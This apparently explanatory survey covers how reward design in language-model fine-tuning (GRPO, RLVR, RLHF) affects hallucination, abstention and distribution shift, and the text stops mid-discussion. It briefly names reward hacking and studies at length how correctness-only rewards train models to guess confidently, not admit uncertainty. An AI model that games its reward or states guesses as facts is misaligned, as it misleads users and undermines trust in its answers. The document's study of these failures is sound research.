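# Reward design, hallucination and distribution shift in fine-tuned language models

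## Rewards, hallucinations and three kinds of distribution shift

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text, and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers train a general model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller amount of chosen material so that it follows instructions and solves problems. Much of this fine-tuning now relies on rewards. A program or a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Language models also hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods as fluently as truths. Some rewards appear to make hallucination worse, and their effects may change on questions unlike the ones used in training.

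### Where a reward enters training

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. It acquires grammar, facts and some ability to reason, and it already hallucinates before any reward is introduced. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses, still without a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes several training methods as one formula. For SFT, it leaves the reward function blank and weights every example equally, so a false sentence in an example response counts as much as a true one.

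A reward first appears in the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, described the method. A reward model learns from people's judgements of responses to give any prompt and response a single score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. Researchers call the language model the policy, because it maps a prompt to a probability for each response, and they call one complete sampled response, reasoning included, a rollout. Reward models usually learn from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) that such training constrains only the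 difference between two scores. A score therefore has no fixed meaning on its own, and a high score does not have to mean that the response is true.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, replaces the reward model with a check that a program can run. Each training prompt has its own verifier. For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key; for an instruction such as a formatting constraint, it tests whether the response complies. A correct response earns a fixed reward, and any other response earns 0. Applied to factual questions, this rule is a correctness-only reward, under which abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know") earns the same 0 as a wrong answer. DeepSeek used rule-based checks for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) because it had found trained reward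 models prone to reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the reward while doing worse on the goal the reward was meant to represent.

The stages do not always come in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the order of training stages for several open models. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model), then RLVR. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO. One version of OLMo 3 7B went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Models described as "after reward-based training" can therefore have quite different training histories.

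### How a score changes the model

Many of the systems trained with verifiable rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced. For each training question the current policy samples a group of rollouts, 64 of them in DeepSeekMath and 16 in DeepSeek-R1. The reward function scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

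Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i and Aᵢ is its advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the other attempts at the same question. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of the other six, in proportion to these numbers. A clipping rule stops a single update from benefiting from very large changes in probability.

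An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a sentence in the middle of the reasoning more or less likely based on the final answer, regardless of the sentence's content. DeepSeekMath also describes a version that scores each reasoning step, but this needs a reward model that can judge steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving larger advantages on questions where nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If one rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.9; if eight are correct, each correct rollout gets 1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.5. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of fully open models, drops the division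 for this reason. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the usual convention sets every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update.

Most of these methods add a KL penalty, a term that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the model from which reinforcement learning started. Training maximizes

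expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy itself produces, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, and its value varies a great deal. DeepSeekMath used 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so that the anchor moved too. Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty altogether and call this common practice. Two papers can both report training with GRPO and have allowed very different amounts of change.

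### What counts as a hallucination

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use "hallucination" for fluent text that is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. A slightly fuller definition is more useful for studying rewards. A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as true, that is false or has no basis. If a question has no answer, any substantive answer to it counts as a hallucination. Researchers test for hallucinations in different ways, and the tests can give conflicting results for the same response.

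The clearest case of hallucination is a false statement of fact. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Checking the answer against known facts catches the error. But if the user had supplied a document that named Jeddah as the capital and asked for an answer based on it, a test of whether the response agrees with the document would pass the same answer.

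A claim can also be true without being supported by a given text. In another of their examples, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", a detail missing from the reference text. This addition is a hallucination under a test of support but may not be under a test of factual accuracy, because it may well be true. Huang and colleagues base their classification on this difference. They use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the user's instructions, the supplied text and the rest of the response.

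Some questions have no answer. In an illustration by Alansari and Luqman, a model is asked who first travelled to Mars and replies that it was Sarah Collins, in 2022. Nobody has been to Mars, so the right response is to decline or to correct the premise. A benchmark made up only of questions with known answers cannot detect this failure, because a model could get every item right and still invent a name when a question has no answer. Testing only unanswerable questions doesn't work either, since a model that declined everything would pass.

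### Wrong answers and the willingness to answer

Even when everyone agrees on what is false, the number of false answers depends on two quantities. The attempt rate is the share of questions on which the model gives an answer and does not abstain. Accuracy when attempting is the share of those answers that are right. It follows by arithmetic that

share of wrong answers = attempt rate × (1 − accuracy when attempting)

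Consider two invented models, A and B, on the same 100 answerable questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 100 | 60 |
| Right | 45 | 42 |
| Wrong | 55 | 18 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy when attempting | 45% | 70% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 1.00 × 0.55 = 55% | 0.60 × 0.30 = 18% |

Ranking by right answers puts A ahead, 45 to 42, although A gives three times as many wrong answers. The phrase "hallucination rate" is also ambiguous. For B, it could mean 18% of all questions or 30% of attempted questions. For A, which never abstains, the two rates are the same.

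Suppose that fine-tuning turned B into A. Wrong answers have risen by 37. If the model had attempted all 100 questions at its old accuracy of 70%, it would have given 30 wrong answers, 12 more than before, so the other 25 seem to come from worse accuracy. But the model may not have lost any knowledge. If it still gets the same 42 of the original 60 right, then it got 3 right and 37 wrong on the 40 questions it used to decline, as we would expect if it had been declining the questions it knew least about. Accuracy when attempting can therefore fall just because the model attempts more questions, and readers cannot distinguish this from a loss of knowledge if a study reports only the attempt rate or only accuracy when attempting. On unanswerable questions, accuracy when attempting is zero by definition, so the share of wrong answers equals the attempt rate.

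### Input shift, reward-model shift and policy drift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a system and the data it receives later. In reward-based fine-tuning, this mismatch can arise in three places.

Input shift occurs when the prompts differ from those used in training. For example, a model fine-tuned on arithmetic word problems may later have to answer questions about drug interactions. DeepSeekMath drew its reinforcement-learning questions from material related to two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, so it treats every other benchmark as outside the training domain. The kind of question can also change while the subject stays the same, as when a model trained only on answerable history questions is given one with a false premise.

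Reward-model shift occurs when a reward model scores answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if it learned from comparisons of short answers to everyday questions, its scores for long technical answers may not reflect their quality. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning changes. A program that compares answers with a key isn't trained, so it avoids this shift, but it can still reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

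Policy drift is the shift of a policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model during fine-tuning. If a model abstains on 40 of 100 questions before training and on 5 of the same questions afterwards, the policy has drifted even though the prompts have not changed. Drift is not a fault in itself, since training has no effect unless it changes the policy.

Drift can cause reward-model shift even when the prompts stay fixed, because the policy starts to produce kinds of responses that the reward model wasn't trained on. DeepSeekMath addresses this by retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the policy, with 10% of older data mixed in. The KL penalty restrains drift more directly, but it is computed on training prompts, so it doesn't directly limit how far the policy's answers move on other prompts, which are the ones that matter under input shift.

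### A reward is a function and a set of prompts

The formula in DeepSeekMath treats the data source and the reward function as separate components of a training method. A reward function may assign a score to any possible answer, but it changes the policy only through the rollouts that the policy samples on prompts where training applies that reward.

A rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer can reinforce different behaviour depending on the training questions. If the questions are so easy that every rollout is right, all advantages are zero, and the scores for abstentions and errors have no effect. On obscure questions, where some rollouts abstain and others guess wrongly, the same rule makes abstaining more likely because it scores better than the wrong guesses in its group. With a correctness-only reward, every rollout on an unanswerable question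 earns 0 because none can be correct, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages inventing an answer. A reward for abstaining also cannot reinforce abstention if the policy never samples it.

Filtering largely determines which prompts a model learns from. Before training the 7-billion-parameter version of their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt from the starting checkpoint and discarded every prompt with a pass rate above 62.5%. During training they also removed groups of rollouts whose rewards were all equal. Only some of the collected prompts therefore affected the policy, and a different starting model would have led to a different selection because its pass rates would have differed.

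DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor to DeepSeek-R1, by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, without SFT. The company reports that R1-Zero performed poorly at writing and answering open-domain questions, and attributes this to rule-based training that focused narrowly on reasoning tasks. But the rule-based reward, the narrow choice of prompts and the absence of SFT were all present together, so the result alone does not show how much each contributed. Similarly, when a model hallucinates more or less after reward-based training, the change alone does not show how much is due to the reward.

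## The argument that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

The best-known argument that scoring encourages hallucination comes from three researchers at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues claimed that training and evaluation both reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Nature* later published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), whose title mentions only evaluation. The difference matters because an evaluation score ranks existing models, while a reward changes a model during training.

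The argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining leaves a model uncertain about some facts.
2. If a score gives abstentions and errors the same 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining.
3. Developers train models on such scores and use them to choose between models.
4. Training finds the behaviour that the score favours.

If all four claims hold, fine-tuned models will guess where they are uncertain, and many of the guesses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove mathematical versions of the claims about pretraining and guessing. Their evidence for the claims about developers and training is more limited, consisting of a survey of ten benchmarks and some experiments on finished models.

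### Errors that arise before any reward

A model can pick up the falsehoods in its training text. Kalai and colleagues consider a harder case, in which every training text is true. A model that always writes "I don't know" would make no errors, so the proof has to rely on a property that pretraining produces, called calibration. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

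The proof links writing a text to answering a yes-or-no question: is this response valid? Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random errors from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier on this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the verdict is "valid"; otherwise it is "error". Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper states that

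generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generative error rate is the probability that a text written by the model is an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly. The factor of 2 comes from the errors that the classifier accepts as valid. Each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the test, since errors make up half the test in equal shares. The model writes each of these errors with a probability above 1/|E|, so each adds more than twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate.

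The two subtractions arise because the classifier can also reject valid texts. It rejects any text to which the model assigns a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model writes such texts about as often as they appear in the training data. At most |V| of them are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the model writes a valid one with a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the low-probability texts it writes must be errors. The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. For a birthday in a fixed format, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about 0.005.

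The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the training data and the share of the model's own output that fall above the threshold. A model that always abstains has a large δ unless the training text also consists mostly of abstentions, so the theorem does not imply that it makes errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to training text. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of this loss as all the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective, so it need not keep δ small. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala (2025) pointed to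 OpenAI's results for GPT-4, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and later training reduced both hallucination and calibration. The theorem thus explains errors that exist before any training with rewards, but it places little constraint on a model that later training has made less calibrated.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound is strongest for facts that follow no pattern, which Kalai and Vempala studied as "arbitrary" facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They found no statistical reason for models to hallucinate on "systematic" facts, which follow from rules. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If the date is missing from the training data, a classifier can do no better than chance at telling the right date from the wrong ones. Its misclassification rate is then about one half. The bound is twice that rate,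 or about 1, so almost every date the model gives will be wrong.

To estimate how often such missing facts come up, Kalai and Vempala used the Good–Turing estimate. For example, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species seen exactly once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about a fifth. The corresponding quantity for a language model is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

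The full bound in the *Nature* paper, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% if N is 100 million but only about 8% if N is one million. The 20% figure is therefore an approximation for very large datasets.

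The bound is also close to the best possible. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. The learner memorizes every answer in the training data. On any other question, it abstains at the rate found in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random.

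Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), tested the relationship in simulations, and Kalai and colleagues describe the results as largely supportive. But the coefficients varied so much with the type of model, its capacity and the data that Miao and Kearns treated the relationship as qualitative. The singleton rate also does not account for some hallucinations. Books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the model represents the facts poorly, even though the data contain them.

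The theorem also assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. They list input shift as a separate cause of error, such as when a model wrongly answers whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

### When guessing beats abstaining

Suppose that a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

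p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − (1 − p)L

If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p) when it answers. Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L). For a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, the expected score of answering is 0.3 when L = 0, so the model should answer. When L = 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it should abstain. It should also abstain when L = 3, because the threshold is 0.75 and the expected score is 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8.

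Ordinary accuracy is the case L = 0, where any chance of being right justifies a guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the preprint, gives the example of guessing someone's birthday. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns none. Access to a search engine does not change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing. Guessing and abstaining score the same only on unanswerable questions.

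A scorer can set the same threshold without negative marks by giving abstentions L/(1 + L) and wrong answers 0. With L = 3, an abstention earns 0.75. The two schemes differ only by a shift and a rescaling, so GRPO, which normalizes rewards within each group, would compute the same advantages under both.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and several national exams do it or have done it. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. For example, the prompt might specify that wrong answers lose one point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With a closed rubric, the prompt omits the scoring, and the model cannot know whether to answer at 30% confidence. An open rubric still depends on how well the model estimates its own accuracy. A model that is right 30% of the time but behaves as if it were right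 80% of the time will answer even when the penalty is L = 3.

### How benchmarks treat abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks behind four public leaderboards to show that accuracy dominates evaluation. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a response that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair response that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score below a falsehood. The survey supports the claim that influential benchmarks rarely reward abstention, though not all of them are relevant to factual guessing. Of the nine, SWE-bench tests whether a software patch works, and IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions such as a ban on commas.

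Kalai and colleagues then compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model once with the plain questions and once with an open rubric that gave credit only for right answers, so the model should always make its best guess.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question: right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Plain question: wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
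| Plain question: abstained | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess: right | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Told to guess: wrong | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Told to guess: abstained | 0.4% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini even though it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. Its lower accuracy on the plain questions therefore came from its willingness to abstain. An earlier comparison in OpenAI's post, with figures from the GPT-5 system card, shows the same pattern: o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the newer model got 22% right and 26% wrong.

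The same comparison also counts against the strong premise that developers choose models by accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, although GPT-5-mini was less accurate on plain SimpleQA questions and abstained far more often. *Paper close reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about the preprint's abstract and introduction, raises a similar difficulty. If developers train models to maximize benchmark scores, it is unclear why hallucination has fallen in the leading closed models while those scores have kept rising.

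### A method that reduces errors and lowers accuracy

The main experiment in the *Nature* paper tests whether scoring by accuracy discourages developers from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again on SimpleQA. With the method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. The method returns the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. The table gives the mean score without the method, then with it.

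| Model | Rubric unstated, L = 0 | Rubric unstated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

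The first column of scores is accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The second column subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so the difference between the two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check lowers this share from about 44% to 14%, while accuracy falls by only 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors.

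With the rubric stated, the check raises every score. For L = 0, however, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers, since abstaining is pointless there. The improvement in that column therefore shows that a second attempt can help a model guess, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy. By the earlier derivation, a check that leads to abstention lowers the expected score when L = 0, unless the abandoned answers had no chance of being right.

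Even without the check, stating the rubric raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, without any retraining. But the adjustment was incomplete, because with penalties of 3 and 9 stated in the prompt, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have done better by abstaining on every question.

These results on prompts and scoring rules show how a choice of metric can make a useful method look bad. The experiment did not train any model, so it cannot show that accuracy-based training caused the original errors.

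### From an evaluation score to a training reward

A benchmark can affect a model even when its score isn't used as the reward. If developers repeatedly compare training recipes and keep the one with higher accuracy, they may favour recipes that produce more guessing. Kalai and colleagues refer to this kind of selection when they write that developers effectively optimize scores throughout development, in their choice of data, architectures and algorithms, but they do not measure how often it happens. OpenAI is more cautious in its post, where it concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

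Vempala went further in his talk, moving from the observation that current evaluations are binary to the claim that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as badly as errors. A survey of benchmarks cannot establish that claim, because it is about rewards. The claim is true of a correctness-only reward on factual questions, but it need not be true of RLHF, where people may prefer an honest abstention to a confident error and the reward model may learn that preference. The preprint itself cites evidence that RLHF and DPO have reduced some hallucinations.

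Even when the training reward has the right form, the mathematics describes the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the rules, but a policy learns only from the rollouts it samples. If some of its sampled answers to a question are right, a correctness-only reward scores its abstentions below the group's mean, so GRPO makes them less likely. The score could plausibly shape behaviour this way, but neither version of the paper compares models trained with different rewards.

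The LessWrong post also points to a different cause. Human graders and reward models can rate a plausible falsehood as true. The reward then favours a false answer even when the model could have given the right one. Changing the credit for abstention would not correct that error.

### Whether a model can abstain at the right time

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, must always produce a next token and has no internal way to withhold an answer. In their view, a low token probability reflects a lack of similar text in the training data and doesn't show that the model can detect gaps in its knowledge. Incentives could therefore change how a model phrases its output but not whether it can detect when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their own experiments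 with a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured body of knowledge and makes the model abstain when a claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers.

Those experiments show that an external check can work in the domains they tested, but they do not show that training cannot teach a model to abstain. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce "I don't know" as a pattern of tokens, but they deny that it can do so at appropriate times. The figures for GPT-5-mini suggest otherwise. On plain questions it attempted 36.8% of SimpleQA and got 43% of those right. When told to guess, it attempted another 61.7% of the questions and got only about 9% of those right, which added 5.8 percentage points to its share of right answers. The model had abstained mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong, so something in it tracked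 its chances of being right.

If models can choose when to abstain, they might learn to guess only in exams. The LessWrong post suggests training a model to do this on multiple-choice evaluations, and open rubrics rely on a similar ability to follow the stated rules. The post also describes informal tests of a question from the preprint that asks for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if the model knows it. DeepSeek's chat model invented a date three times in a row. When the prompt explicitly allowed it to say that it did not know, the same model declined to answer. A few trials on one question are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show that small changes in wording can matter.

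High accuracy on benchmarks therefore need not mean more guessing in ordinary use. That depends on whether habits learned on exam-like prompts carry over to other prompts, which is a problem of input shift. An open rubric, which tells the model how answers are scored, does not remove this problem because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers.

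## What rewarding only correct answers does to abstention

A correctness-only reward gives abstentions the same score as wrong answers, so GRPO makes abstentions less likely on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly.

### One question, eight rollouts

Suppose that a policy answers the same question eight times under GRPO. One rollout is correct, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". The rewards have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33, which gives these advantages:

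| Outcome | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage of each | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| Abstained | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.76 |

The figure of 2.65 is √7. In general, a lone correct rollout in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity in its analysis of error penalties.

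The update makes wrong answers and abstentions less likely by the same amount. If training continued on this question until every rollout was correct, the policy would neither abstain nor hallucinate on it. Any harm has to come from the effect on other questions, which the model answers with the same weights.

There are two reasons to expect such an effect. First, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so if the two abstentions receive −0.76 in total, the six attempts receive +0.76, even though five of them were wrong. The update favours attempting on balance in every group with at least one correct answer and at least one abstention. Second, "I don't know" is the same few words whatever the question, while wrong answers differ from one question to the next. Making "I don't know" less likely on one question could therefore plausibly make it less likely on many others, whereas making one wrong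 date less likely has little effect on other wrong dates.

If the correct rollout had been wrong too, the reward would produce no update. The model's behavior on questions it never gets right, where abstaining would help most, therefore depends on habits it learns from questions it sometimes gets right. Some developers train only on questions it sometimes gets right. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, discarded every question that their model always or never answered correctly in a trial run.

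### The hallucination-tax experiment

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether training on solvable problems changes behaviour on unsolvable ones. The "tax" is a loss of abstention after reinforcement learning, which leaves the model inventing answers to questions that have none. They used four open models: two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition mathematics problems, of which they held out 300 for evaluation.

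They trained with PPO, which compares each rollout with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group mean. The exact numbers in the GRPO example therefore don't apply, but the effect is in the same direction, because an abstention that earns 0 is below that estimate whenever the estimate is positive.

Every question carried an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. The reward function then had two branches:

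- On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0.
- On an unanswerable problem, an abstention earned 1 and any substantive answer earned 0.

The ordinary training run used only answerable problems, so the second branch of the reward never applied and the models were rewarded only for correct answers. After this run, all four models abstained less on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of unanswerable mathematics word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of the questions before the run and 8% after it, so its hallucination rate rose from 70% to 92%.

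Song and colleagues report that abstention fell by more than 80% in relative terms in the largest case. Before reinforcement learning, the models' average abstention rates across the unanswerable sets were only between 0 and about 20%, so most of the hallucinations on these questions were already present.

### Adding problems that have no answer

To restore abstention, Song and colleagues built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter DeepScaleR problems by deleting a necessary fact, making a condition vague or unrealistic, referring to something the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. For example, a problem about subsets of the integers from 1 to 2015 was changed to refer only to "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a random sample and judged about 87% of the alterations valid. Roughly one in eight of the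 new problems may have been faulty, and the model was rewarded for declining any that still had an answer.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems and repeated the training. The table compares each model after training without SUM and after training with it. The last row gives the unweighted mean accuracy on five answerable mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
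|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained on UMWP | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Abstained on SelfAware | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Abstained on SUM test set | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| Mean accuracy | 52.8% → 50.0% | 53.4% → 49.8% | 49.4% → 47.2% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

Adding SUM to the training data lowers accuracy on answerable benchmarks by 2 to 4 points on average. The largest single drop was 10 points, on a benchmark of only 40 problems. Accuracy fell further with larger shares of SUM. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from about 36% to 25%. For the answerable benchmarks, Song and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the model declining solvable problems and how much from wrong answers.

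The most surprising result is on SelfAware, a set of 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Although the models were trained only on mathematics, three of the four declined at least 70% of these questions. Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge rather than merely picking up surface cues. The test doesn't establish that, because every answerable benchmark in the study was mathematical. A model that had learned to decline anything outside mathematics would also score 99% on SelfAware. Ruling this out would require testing the models on factual questions with known answers. The scoring also counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so some of the improvement may come from learning the required format.

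In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) also start from the observation that reinforcement learning can encourage guessing on unanswerable questions. Their reward checks whether the model correctly identifies the missing information as well as whether it abstains, which makes the reward harder to earn with blanket refusals. They report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way abstained more appropriately on unanswerable questions, including those in SelfAware, and still did well on answerable ones.

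Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely changed on the two mathematical sets when SUM made up 10% of its training problems. With 30%, its average abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose to about 90%. The reason may be that the model rarely samples "I don't know" on mathematics problems, so more unanswerable problems give the reward more chances to reinforce an abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) reported a similar problem on open-ended questions, where a reward for abstention failed to reduce hallucination, mainly because the starting model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

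### One reward function, two sets of questions

The two training runs used the same reward function and differed only in their problems. After training on solvable problems alone, the three larger models declined less than 10% of unanswerable questions, compared with 70% or more when one training problem in ten was unanswerable. The loss of abstention therefore came from combining the reward function with a set of problems on which abstaining was never rewarded.

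This experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the reward. Adding unanswerable problems changed the data, but it also activated the second branch of the reward, so abstentions earned 1 for the first time. Testing the reward itself would mean keeping the problems fixed and changing only the score for abstaining.

The fall in abstention after ordinary training is also hard to attribute to the reward, because Song and colleagues had no control run in which a model learned from the same problems without a reward, for instance by imitating worked solutions. Imitation can also reduce abstention. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning on factual answers reduced it to zero in both models they tested.

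The starting model also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained search agents, which are language models that query a search engine and read the results before answering. The agents could reply "not enough information", and they received a binary reward for whether the final answer was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable questions in the training data and tested the agents on three benchmarks of ordinary questions that require combining several facts. They ran one series starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and another starting from the same model after fine-tuning it on 5,000 search trajectories from a stronger model.

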